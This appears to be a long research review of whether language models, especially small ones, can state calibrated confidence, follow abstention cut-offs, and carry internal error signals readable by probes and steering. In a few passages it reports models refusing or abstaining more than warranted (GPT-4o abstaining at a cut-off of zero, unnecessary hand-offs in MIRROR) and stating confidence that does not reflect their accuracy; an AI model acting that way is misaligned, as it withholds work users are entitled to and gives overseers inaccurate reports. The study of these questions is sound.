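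Part of the 0.67 comes from mixing easy and hard datasets, since answers to hard questions change more often and are wrong more often. On SuperGPQA, the hardest of the four, 59% of wrong answers changed, but so did 41% of right ones. The method also does little when a model already answers most questions correctly. On a common-sense test where Qwen3 4B was right 86% of the time, the errors the method removed and the right answers it lost cancelled out.

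It is also unclear whether the "I don't know" option itself matters, because small models can change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. When Rath reran small models on questions about social stereotypes with a different random seed, from under 1% to 27% of their refusals became stereotyped answers, depending on the model. Asking twice, or adding a different fifth option, might therefore pick up much of the same signal. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not include either comparison.

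The paper compares Second Guess with self-evaluation, in which a model abstains if it judges its own answer to be wrong. The main measure, composite risk, adds the remaining wrong answers to the right ones lost through abstention. It fell from 40% to 29% with Second Guess and to 33% with self-evaluation. However, the self-evaluation figure appears to leave out the lost right answers. On the common-sense test, Llama 3.1 8B began with 80 right answers and kept only 58 after self-evaluation, yet its listed composite risk of 9% counts only its nine remaining errors. Second Guess's advantage is therefore probably larger than the paper reports.

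Repeating a question or adding an extra option can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time. Half of the wrong answers stayed the same when the extra option was added. Some of these probably matched by chance, since a model guessing at random among four options repeats its answer a quarter of the time, but many are likely to be errors that the model makes as consistently as it gives its right answers.

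## Can models follow a stated confidence cut-off?

Adding a confidence cut-off to an abstention instruction lets a developer choose how cautious the model should be. It also gives researchers a more precise test than a general instruction to admit doubt, because they can change only the number. A model that follows the instruction declines more questions as the cut-off rises, starting with those it is least confident about.

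In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on GPT-4o, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Gemma 3 27B. They turned 1,000 short factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions, which each model first answered with no way to abstain. They measured the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling. Because they did this before mentioning abstention, the cut-off could not influence the measurement.

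The models then answered the same questions with a new instruction. If they were more than *T*% confident, they should give the number of their answer, and otherwise output "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. *T* ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The researchers summarised the results with a logistic model:

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

*C* is the confidence in percent, *D* is how easy the question is, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The coefficient β<sub>T</sub> measures how strongly abstention responds to the cut-off, and β<sub>C</sub> how strongly it responds to confidence. For GPT-4o they were about 0.033 and −0.058. A ten-point rise in the cut-off therefore multiplied the odds of abstaining by 1.4, and a ten-point rise in confidence multiplied them by 0.56.

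A model that only compares its confidence with the cut-off weights them equally, so the ratio −β<sub>C</sub>/β<sub>T</sub>, called the scale, is 1. Its β<sub>T</sub> is very large, because it switches from always answering to always abstaining as soon as *T* passes *C*. The last two columns below show the results of the fitted formulas for an answer with 80% confidence, ignoring question difficulty.

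| Model | β<sub>T</sub> | Scale | Abstention at cut-off 50% | Abstention at cut-off 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.033 | 1.80 | 53% | 80% |
| Qwen 80B | 0.034 | 1.49 | 36% | 69% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.025 | 1.05 | 34% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.060 | 0.66 | 45% | 90% |
| Exact rule-follower | very large | 1 | 0% | 100% |

All four models responded to both the cut-off and their own confidence, but only loosely. DeepSeek weighted the two almost equally, but it responded so gradually that it would withhold a third of the answers it should give at a 50% cut-off. GPT-4o was too cautious, and by the fitted formula it would abstain more than half the time when its confidence was below 54%, even at a cut-off of 0, when it should always answer. Raising the cut-off by ten points improved the accuracy of its remaining answers by only about one percentage point.

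Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's activations directly. They took the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model answered new questions with an option to abstain. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence, 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence, and about 28% without intervention. They attribute two thirds of the effect to changed confidence and about a quarter to a changed decision rule. This split is uncertain because they chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so the intervention may also have acted directly on the choice to abstain.

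### Twenty paraphrases of one instruction

The results for Gemma in the table come from a second attempt. In the first attempt, which used the prompt that worked on GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the cut-off reached 80%, and on about 34% above that, so the instruction had almost no effect over most of the range. The regression found no significant effect of the cut-off (p = 0.086). This is hard to reconcile with those rates, because a rise of that size should be easy to detect with 1,000 questions per cut-off.

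The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a cut-off of 100%, 13 of them led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions. This cut-off tests only compliance, because no answer can be more than 100% certain and the model should therefore always abstain, however well it can predict its own errors.

The main experiment used the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at that cut-off. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can respond at all, but it means that Gemma's β<sub>T</sub>, the highest of the four, comes from the best of 20 wordings, while the other models were each tested with only one.

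When free to abstain but given no cut-off, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, compared with 27 to 82% for the other models. The researchers left it out of the analysis and do not report looking for a better prompt wording. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, so a weak response to one prompt is not limited to small models.

### What would establish that an instruction has no effect?

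If 7 out of 20 wordings fail on a model that can respond, a study with a single wording has about a one-in-three chance of missing the effect. With five wordings, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 0.5% if they fail independently. Paraphrases from one source may not fail independently, so it is better to vary the instruction's structure as well as its vocabulary.

To show that stated cut-offs have no effect, a study also needs to test a range of them, since a model might treat 50% and 70% alike and still react to 95%. The model's abstention rate must have room to change, because a model that already declines nearly every question at 50% cannot decline many more at 90%.

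Even then, failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none, so the researcher should report how large an effect the data still allow. Suppose a model abstains on none of 500 questions. If its true rate of abstention were *p*, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{500}$$

which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. At 95% confidence, the test rules out rates above 0.6% but nothing lower. With only 20 questions, it would rule out only rates above 14%. The same reasoning applies to the difference between two cut-offs, which is the better measure of whether a model uses the number.

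### Cut-offs in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters

The most thorough test on small models meets part of this standard. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (SmolLM3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3), each at three stages of post-training. The prompts told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below the cut-off. Some prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often models abstained on 500 factual questions and includes some of the other models Moon tested for comparison.

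| Model | Rule only, 50% | Rule only, 90% | Rule and line, 50% | Rule and line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

The added line had a very large effect on abstention, while changing the stated cut-off had almost none. Among the 12 small versions, raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% with the line in place lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, the stricter cut-off lowered abstention by 5.5 points. On an average of 13.5% of questions, the decisions also followed a pattern that no fixed level of confidence can produce, such as declining to answer at a 50% cut-off but answering at 90%.

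At 93%, abstention had little room to rise, but Mistral, Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B had plenty, and theirs rose by at most 3.4 points. A model could also follow the rule and still abstain at a constant high rate if its estimates were poor and it rated nearly every answer as less than 50% likely to be right. Moon obtained better estimates by asking the models whether their answers were true and correcting the resulting probabilities against known answers. A program that applied the cut-offs to these estimates answered 46% of the questions at the 50% cut-off, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The models themselves answered 7 to 9% at all three.

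Wording mattered here as much as it did for Gemma. At a fixed cut-off of 75%, average abstention was 10% with one paraphrase and 35% with another. A plain instruction to say "I don't know", with no cut-off, produced 55% abstention.

By the standard above, Moon's study has a range of cut-offs and a tight upper bound, but it varied the number in only two wordings, with and without the added line. If wordings failed as often as they did with Gemma, and independently, both would fail about one time in eight even on a model that can respond. The study therefore shows that these two prompts do not make small models follow a cut-off, but it does not rule out that another prompt would. It also gives no sign of a capability threshold between 8 and 32 billion parameters, since both of its 32B models were just as unresponsive. The larger models in the DeepMind study may have done better because of that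 study's wording or multiple-choice format.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

Moon then ran a test in which models didn't have to estimate their own confidence. Each model was shown its own answer, the probability that the answer was right, and a cut-off of either 50% or 90%, and had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is between the two cut-offs, the model should answer at the lower one and abstain at the higher one. If it is outside that range, switching cut-offs should make no difference. Moon's score is the effect of switching when the probability is inside the range minus the effect when it is outside, so a model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and a model that ignores the cut-off scores 0.

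The 12 small versions averaged 0.037 (confidence interval 0.034 to 0.039). Moon had decided in advance that an upper bound below 0.10 would count as a clear failure to apply the cut-off. The score is demanding, since a model that switched at the right points might get 0.22 if it switched gradually and only 0.05 if it switched very gradually. But the small models also switched at the wrong points. When the cut-off rose by 40 points, the stated probability at which they began to answer rose by only 7 to 31 points in OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, and fell in Tulu 3.

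Size may matter more here. Qwen3 scored 0.15 at 8 billion parameters and 0.46 at 14 billion, and OLMo 2 scored 0.01 at 7 billion and 0.25 at 32 billion. But Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.29, higher than either 32B model, and the figures for models outside the main 12 rest on only 20 questions each. The skill also did not carry over to the models' own decisions. Qwen3 14B, the best performer, barely changed how often it abstained when Moon raised the cut-off without supplying a probability.

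Tulu 3 8B scored 0.05 in this test, but 0.48 when Moon left out the question and answer and gave it only the numbers. So at least one small model can compare a probability with a cut-off to some extent, but it hardly does so when the prompt includes a real question and answer.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A prompt can also imply a cut-off by stating what a mistake costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstention scores 0, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if

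$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer implies a cut-off of 75%, and a penalty of 9 implies 90%. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried penalties of up to 100 points on ten models, from Google's small Gemma 3n E4B to Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models abstained at almost the same rate whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer also changed very little.

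The researchers then applied the correct cut-off to each model's stated confidence themselves. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but all still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Saturation limits how much an externally applied cut-off can help, because a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 99% passes almost any cut-off.

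Leading models respond somewhat to a stated cut-off. Moon quotes results from Kalai and colleagues in which four of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the cut-off rose. On similar questions, none of Moon's four small models, in their released versions, abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. But the leading models responded too little to benefit. At both cut-offs, all eight models would have scored better by always abstaining.

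Models can also err by refusing too much. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) includes settings in which a right answer earns 4 or 8 points and a wrong one loses 1. If refusing scores zero, the implied confidence cut-offs are 20% and 11%. Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse a four-option question in these settings. According to Moon's summary of the paper, leading models made better choices when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

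A more detailed prompt helped at least one small model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) first told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and it answered only 0.2% of the questions. They then offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which implies a confidence cut-off of 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, Llama chose which questions to decline better than a program that declined the same number by ranking Llama's answers by stated confidence or token probability. Across the models they tested, the reward for abstaining had the strongest influence. The Llama result shows that changing the prompt can move an 8B model from declining almost every question to declining selectively, but it doesn't show that Llama worked out the 70% cut-off.

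### Acting on confidence without reporting it

Some models might use their confidence well in a task that doesn't involve percentages. Ackerman (2025) tested this in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, using two games based on research with animals. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get the highest joint score with a teammate whose record it has seen, either answering each question itself or passing it to the teammate. A model that can use its confidence should pass the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

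Many models did so to some extent. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length, models' choice to answer correlated at most 0.3 with whether they had been right in an earlier test. For the best model, the correlation with how concentrated its token probabilities had been was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the joint score above what either it or its teammate would have scored alone. OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too little, so a bias towards answering may have hidden some of what their confidence could have contributed.

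In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must give a different one, without seeing the earlier answer. To succeed, it has to predict what it would have said. GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both multiple-choice question sets, and neither random guessing nor picking implausible options could explain its results. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on neither set. Both were their makers' cheaper models in 2024, and Ackerman suspects that post-training contributes to such differences. Neither company has published its model's size, and the study included no model known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

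## Do small models detect errors that they do not report?

Cacioli's seven models gave confidence scores that were nearly all at the top of the scale, yet in the Second Guess experiment, models of similar size changed their wrong answers more often than their right ones. This suggests an internal signal of error that stated confidence does not reflect. If small models have such a signal, a developer can read it directly or try to get the model to express it in its output.

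### How to read a signal without asking the model

The method that needs the least computation uses the token probabilities that a model already computes. Researchers use the probability of the whole answer, the average probability per token, the margin between the two most likely tokens, or the entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. These measures can disagree. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) notes that the margin can stay large even when entropy is moderate.

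*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refines repeated sampling with semantic entropy. This method groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups.

A linear probe reads the activations. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers *h* (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5 7B). The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right:

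$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* using questions whose answers they have already marked, and leave the model unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far *h* lies along it.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared these methods on 200 problems.

| Method | AUROC for error detection | Extra cost |
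|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.953 | one pass through the model |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.823 | five times the generation |
| P(True) | 0.721 | one query |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.676 | none |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 | one query |

The probe was trained on labeled examples, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. Stated confidence did as well here as the probability of the whole answer, so internal measures are not always better than the confidence a model states.

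### Self-evaluation from 3 billion parameters upwards

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested whether self-evaluation gets worse as models get smaller. They had five models write answers to questions from TruthfulQA, the exam benchmark MMLU and a set of medical entrance exams, then calculated up to nine confidence scores for each model.

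The simplest score was P(True). The prompt asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", and the score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Other scores used four sampled answers. In the hybrid method, the model chose the best of the four from a list and then judged that answer separately. One version added "None of the above" to the list and subtracted its probability from the score. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, GPT-4.1 answered California three times and Georgia once. The California answers scored 0.98 or 0.99 when judged one at a time, and the Georgia answer scored 0.42.

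The paper's metric, CalAUC, is the same as the AUROC for error detection. The table shows its results averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | Accuracy | P(True) | Hybrid with "None of the above" | Best score on each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (size unpublished) | 54% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 53% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (about 4B) | 35% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
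| Ministral 3 3B | 31% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Accuracy falls by almost half from the top of the table to the bottom, but the AUROCs do not. Kapikiran and colleagues base their claim of stability on the last column, which reports the best of nine scores for each combination of model and question set. A developer would need marked questions to find out which score to use. But the two columns for single methods also show no decline as models get smaller. The worst result is from the 120B model, whose P(True) was no better than guessing.

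The small models' errors may have been easier to spot, and the scores are modest at every size. But the scores provide no evidence that self-evaluation has a capability threshold above 3 billion parameters.

### Token probabilities at 2 billion parameters

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, each with about 2 billion parameters. For each of 100 photographs, the models had to identify the food shown from four options. They saw each photograph undamaged and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, compression and poor light, at three levels of severity. Internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

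Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its token probabilities usually detected errors with an AUROC above 0.9. On undamaged photographs the figures were 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability, but the model made only one mistake there, so 0.92 means only that this one answer had a lower probability than about 91 of the 99 right ones. Conditions with more errors give better evidence:

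| Condition | Errors in 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderately low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In very low light (the last row), accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but average token probability fell by only 0.057 and no longer detected errors better than stated confidence did. SmolVLM's token probabilities were less reliable throughout. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, with the lowest, near chance, also in very low light. Ferdous could rarely get SmolVLM to state a confidence score. In a small pilot, the best of three prompts produced a readable score on one of five attempts.

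These results agree with Wagner's for Gemma 2 2B on text questions. Models of this size can therefore have a useful signal that their stated confidence does not convey.

Someone who sees only the text may have no easy way to detect a model's internal signal of error. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined Apple's on-device model, which stated an average confidence of about 99%. A classifier using only features visible in the output identified the model's confident errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55). Response length gave some indication of errors on mathematics problems (0.68) but almost none on trivia (0.51).

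### Perplexity without hedging

For still smaller models, the evidence comes from Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They trained a 318-million-parameter model on nothing but Classical Chinese, then measured its perplexity on historical statements. Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts a text of *T* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

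where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the model gave to token *t*. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/30 has a perplexity of 30.

Average perplexity was 31 on real events and 75 on invented ones. It was highest, at 133, on real events with an invented detail added. One example said that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination of 1057 and presented the art of flying. Some of the increase may come from unusual word combinations rather than the model's knowledge of history.

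The model's wording did not reflect this difference. It used phrases of doubt in 8.3% of replies to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. Speakers in classical texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of courtesy before giving a detailed answer, and the model copied this habit. During training, the perplexity gap between real and invented events grew, but the rate of doubtful phrases did not trend upward.

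Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on seven English and Japanese models. In the English GPT-2 family, invented history had 1.7 times the perplexity of real history at 124 million parameters and 2.5 times at 1.56 billion. The Japanese models with 110 and 336 million parameters showed no such difference, but one with 1.3 billion did. In these models, the internal signal seems to be missing below some size, but that size depends on the training text, since GPT-2 had the signal at 124 million parameters. None of the eight models expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar questions.

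These models had no instruction tuning, and nobody asked them to express uncertainty. The study therefore suggests that predicting text does not by itself teach a model to express its uncertainty in words, but it does not test whether an instruction could make a model do so.

### Probes that read the prompt

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of a capability threshold for internal signals. They trained linear probes for six "metacognitive states", including self-assessed capability and awareness of being tested. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across the six states and all layers, where guessing would score 0.50. The table shows the results for each model's best layer.

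| Model | Self-assessed capability | Average of six states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Li and colleagues describe this as a phase transition at about 10 billion parameters. But they tested no model between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, so the change could happen anywhere in that range or be gradual. Llama 4 Scout also did little better than the smallest Qwen model, despite having 109 billion parameters.

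A bigger problem is that the probe for self-assessed capability only had to identify the prompt's opening sentence, not predict whether the model would answer correctly. Half the prompts began "You are a mathematical expert with years of experience" and the other half "You are a small model that often makes mistakes." A program that searched the prompt for the word "expert" would have scored 100%. The probes also worked on a new set of factual questions, but those prompts used the same opening sentences.

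The small model's low score probably means that less information about the opening sentence reached the last token of the prompt, where the probe was applied. This may matter for following a system prompt, but it is not evidence that the model lacks information about its own errors.

### Fewer labels can look like a missing signal

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, came closer to testing knowledge by using probes to tell true statements from false ones, such as whether Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. Probe error, defined as 1 minus AUROC, fell smoothly, with no threshold, from 0.18 in Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.056 in the 72B model. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by about 0.86.

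These figures are for probes trained on a million labelled statements. With fewer labels, small models are at a much greater disadvantage. Wu and Wei found that the error for a model of size *N* with *D* labels roughly follows

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{D_0}{D + D_0}$$

*E*(*N*) is the lowest error that the probe can reach on that model, and *D*<sub>0</sub> is the number of labels it needs to get halfway from chance to that error. *D*<sub>0</sub> is about 8,200 for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model. The formula gives the two models AUROCs of about 0.51 and 0.75 with 320 labels, and 0.82 and 0.94 with a million.

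A researcher who used 320 labels would conclude that the 0.5B model has no signal, although a larger training set would reveal a fairly strong one. Li and colleagues trained on 320 examples for each state. Their simpler probe needs fewer labels, so these figures don't carry over directly, but having too few labels may also have lowered the small model's scores in their study.

Judging someone else's statement is also different from detecting one's own mistakes, and the trend with size is less regular for probes that predict whether a model's own answers are right. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports AUROCs of 0.669 at 7 billion parameters, 0.762 at 14 billion and 0.977 at 72 billion. But a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.852, and the paper attributes the lower scores at 7 and 14 billion to training rather than size. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) found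 steady improvement within Qwen3, with the Brier score (lower is better) falling from 0.157 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 at 14 billion. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.81 at both 4 and 8 billion.

### Does the signal concern the model's own errors?

A probe can predict a model's errors from the difficulty of the question alone. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested for this by comparing how well probes on a model's own activations and probes on other models' activations predicted that model's errors. Probes on its own activations were only slightly better or no better on full sets of factual questions, and no better on mathematics.

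Several other studies find that activations add little information beyond the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a classifier given only the text scored 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model, less than 0.04 below the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe picked the right answer in 74% of 73 pairs, but a simple word-frequency classifier did so in 75%. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), most of the "hidden knowledge" that probes find is already in the model's output probabilities once these are properly corrected. Activations raised AUROC by only another 0.008 to 0.076.

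Knowing which questions are difficult still helps a developer choose which answers to check, but a separate program that reads the question might predict difficulty just as well. A high AUROC therefore often doesn't justify saying that the model knows it is wrong. The evidence supports the weaker claim that models with at least 2 billion parameters usually carry information that predicts their errors, and that their stated confidence mostly leaves this information out.

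### Stated confidence and accuracy lie in different directions

Zhang and colleagues measured how closely stated confidence follows token probability in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation tended to rise with size in base models, but stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned models.

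This is partly because larger instruction-tuned models often give their chosen answer a probability near 1, which leaves little variation for the stated score to reflect. Instructing models to base the score on their own output probabilities did not significantly strengthen the relationship. Criticism, praise and irrelevant text before the question all raised stated confidence and weakened its link with token probability.

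In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activations of three models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One probe predicted how often a model solves a problem over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it states. In the Qwen base model, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

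They then compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_{\text{acc}} \cdot w_{\text{conf}}}{\lVert w_{\text{acc}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{conf}}\rVert}$$

The cosine between the two probes' directions would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer, an angle of about 88 degrees or more. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the two probes are almost as unrelated as random directions. Different directions can still share information, so Miao and Ungar also removed from the activations ten directions that predict accuracy. The probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its predictive power, which suggests that stated confidence draws on mostly different information.

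The relationship between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy also depended on the prompt. They were at best weakly aligned (cosine up to 0.26) when the model only rated its confidence, but pointed in opposing directions (cosine as low as −0.63) when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. Developers may therefore do better to ask for confidence in a separate query.

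### Correcting the score by steering

As Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma, Miao and Ungar also steered their models, adding a multiple of a confidence direction *v* to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α raises stated confidence and a negative one lowers it. For each mathematics problem, the accuracy probe estimated how likely the model was to succeed. The researchers then chose α to bring stated confidence to that level. Expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

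The improved scores contain the probe's information, passed on through the model's text, so a developer with access to the activations could skip the steering and show users the probe's estimate directly. The experiment is still informative about saturation because it shows that a model of this size can produce low scores. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 88% without steering and 11% under the strongest downward steering.

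*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, argues from this and related work that uninformative scores are a "readout failure" rather than a limit of capacity. The evidence fits that view for models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, but Miao and Ungar did not test smaller or larger ones. None of the evidence shows that a prompt alone can fix the readout.

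### Failing to act on known weaknesses

A model could also have usable information about its limits and still not act on it. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 16 models of 3 to 671 billion parameters. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects and labelled its below-median subjects as weak. The models then worked on 597 tasks that each combined two subjects, and could answer, use a tool or pass the work on. Wang counted a "confident failure" when a model answered part of a task in a weak subject on its own and got it wrong.

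| Condition | Average rate of confident failure |
|---|---|
| No information about weak subjects | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| External program enforces the decision | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no difference, so a lack of information was not the only obstacle. The added instruction helped somewhat. The large drop in the last row is partly an artifact of the measure, because work the program takes away from a model can't count as that model's failure. Wang also measured overall success, which includes the mistakes of whoever received the work, and it rose from 37% to 48%. About 39% of the transfers were unnecessary.

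Size made little difference to how often models failed without help. The failure rate was 59% for Llama 3.2 3B, 79% for Llama 3.1 8B, 55% for the 70B version and 61% for the 405B. The instruction's effect is an average over all 16 models, so it does not show whether the smallest ones responded less.

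## Is size the limit, or training in following instructions?

A small model might ignore an instruction to express uncertainty because small models are bad at following instructions in general, or because its training did not cover this one. Testing the model on ordinary instructions, such as a length limit, helps separate the two explanations because following them does not require the model to judge its own answers.

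### Ordinary instructions

According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), the benchmark IFEval has about 540 prompts with 25 types of requirement that a program can check, such as length, capital letters or a list format. IFBench is a harder successor with 58 types. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both benchmarks for 15 models. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a model met every requirement.

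| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 55% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 67% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 87% | 43% |
| Hy-MT2 1.8B | 80% | 35% |
| Hy-MT2 7B | 86% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unpublished) | 96% | 71% |

The Qwen models make most of their gains on IFEval by 4 billion parameters. Small models are still far behind Gemini on IFBench. But Tencent's Hy-MT2 1.8B, a translation model, does about as well on IFEval as a Qwen model twice its size, and it matches the 7B version of Hy-MT2 on IFBench.

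Small models have improved much since FLAN's instruction tuning harmed models of 8 billion parameters and below. In 2022, such tuning already improved the small models in Google's Flan-T5 family. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports an average IFEval score of 23.5% for Qwen1.5 1.8B, a model from early 2024. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* gives 73.7% for the slightly smaller Qwen3 1.7B, released a year later.

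A comparison by Liquid AI, which makes small models, also shows how much models of about the same size can differ. On IFEval, Llama 3.2 1B scored 52%, Gemma 3 1B 63%, and the company's own LFM2.5 1.2B 86%. That 34-point range is slightly wider than the gap between Qwen3.5 0.8B and 27B. However, the company's IFEval figures average strict and lenient scoring, according to the model's page on Ollama, a service for running models locally, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. On IFBench, the three models scored 16%, 20% and 47%.

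LFM2.5 1.2B has few parameters, but Liquid AI trained it on 28 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That puts its training compute above the 2022 table's threshold for instruction following.

Further training can also change a single model's score. *STAIF* (2026) gave additional training in following instructions to an 8B version of Tulu 3 that averaged 73% on IFEval and 23% on IFBench. Its scores rose to 92% and 53%. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 92% and 46% in the same comparison.

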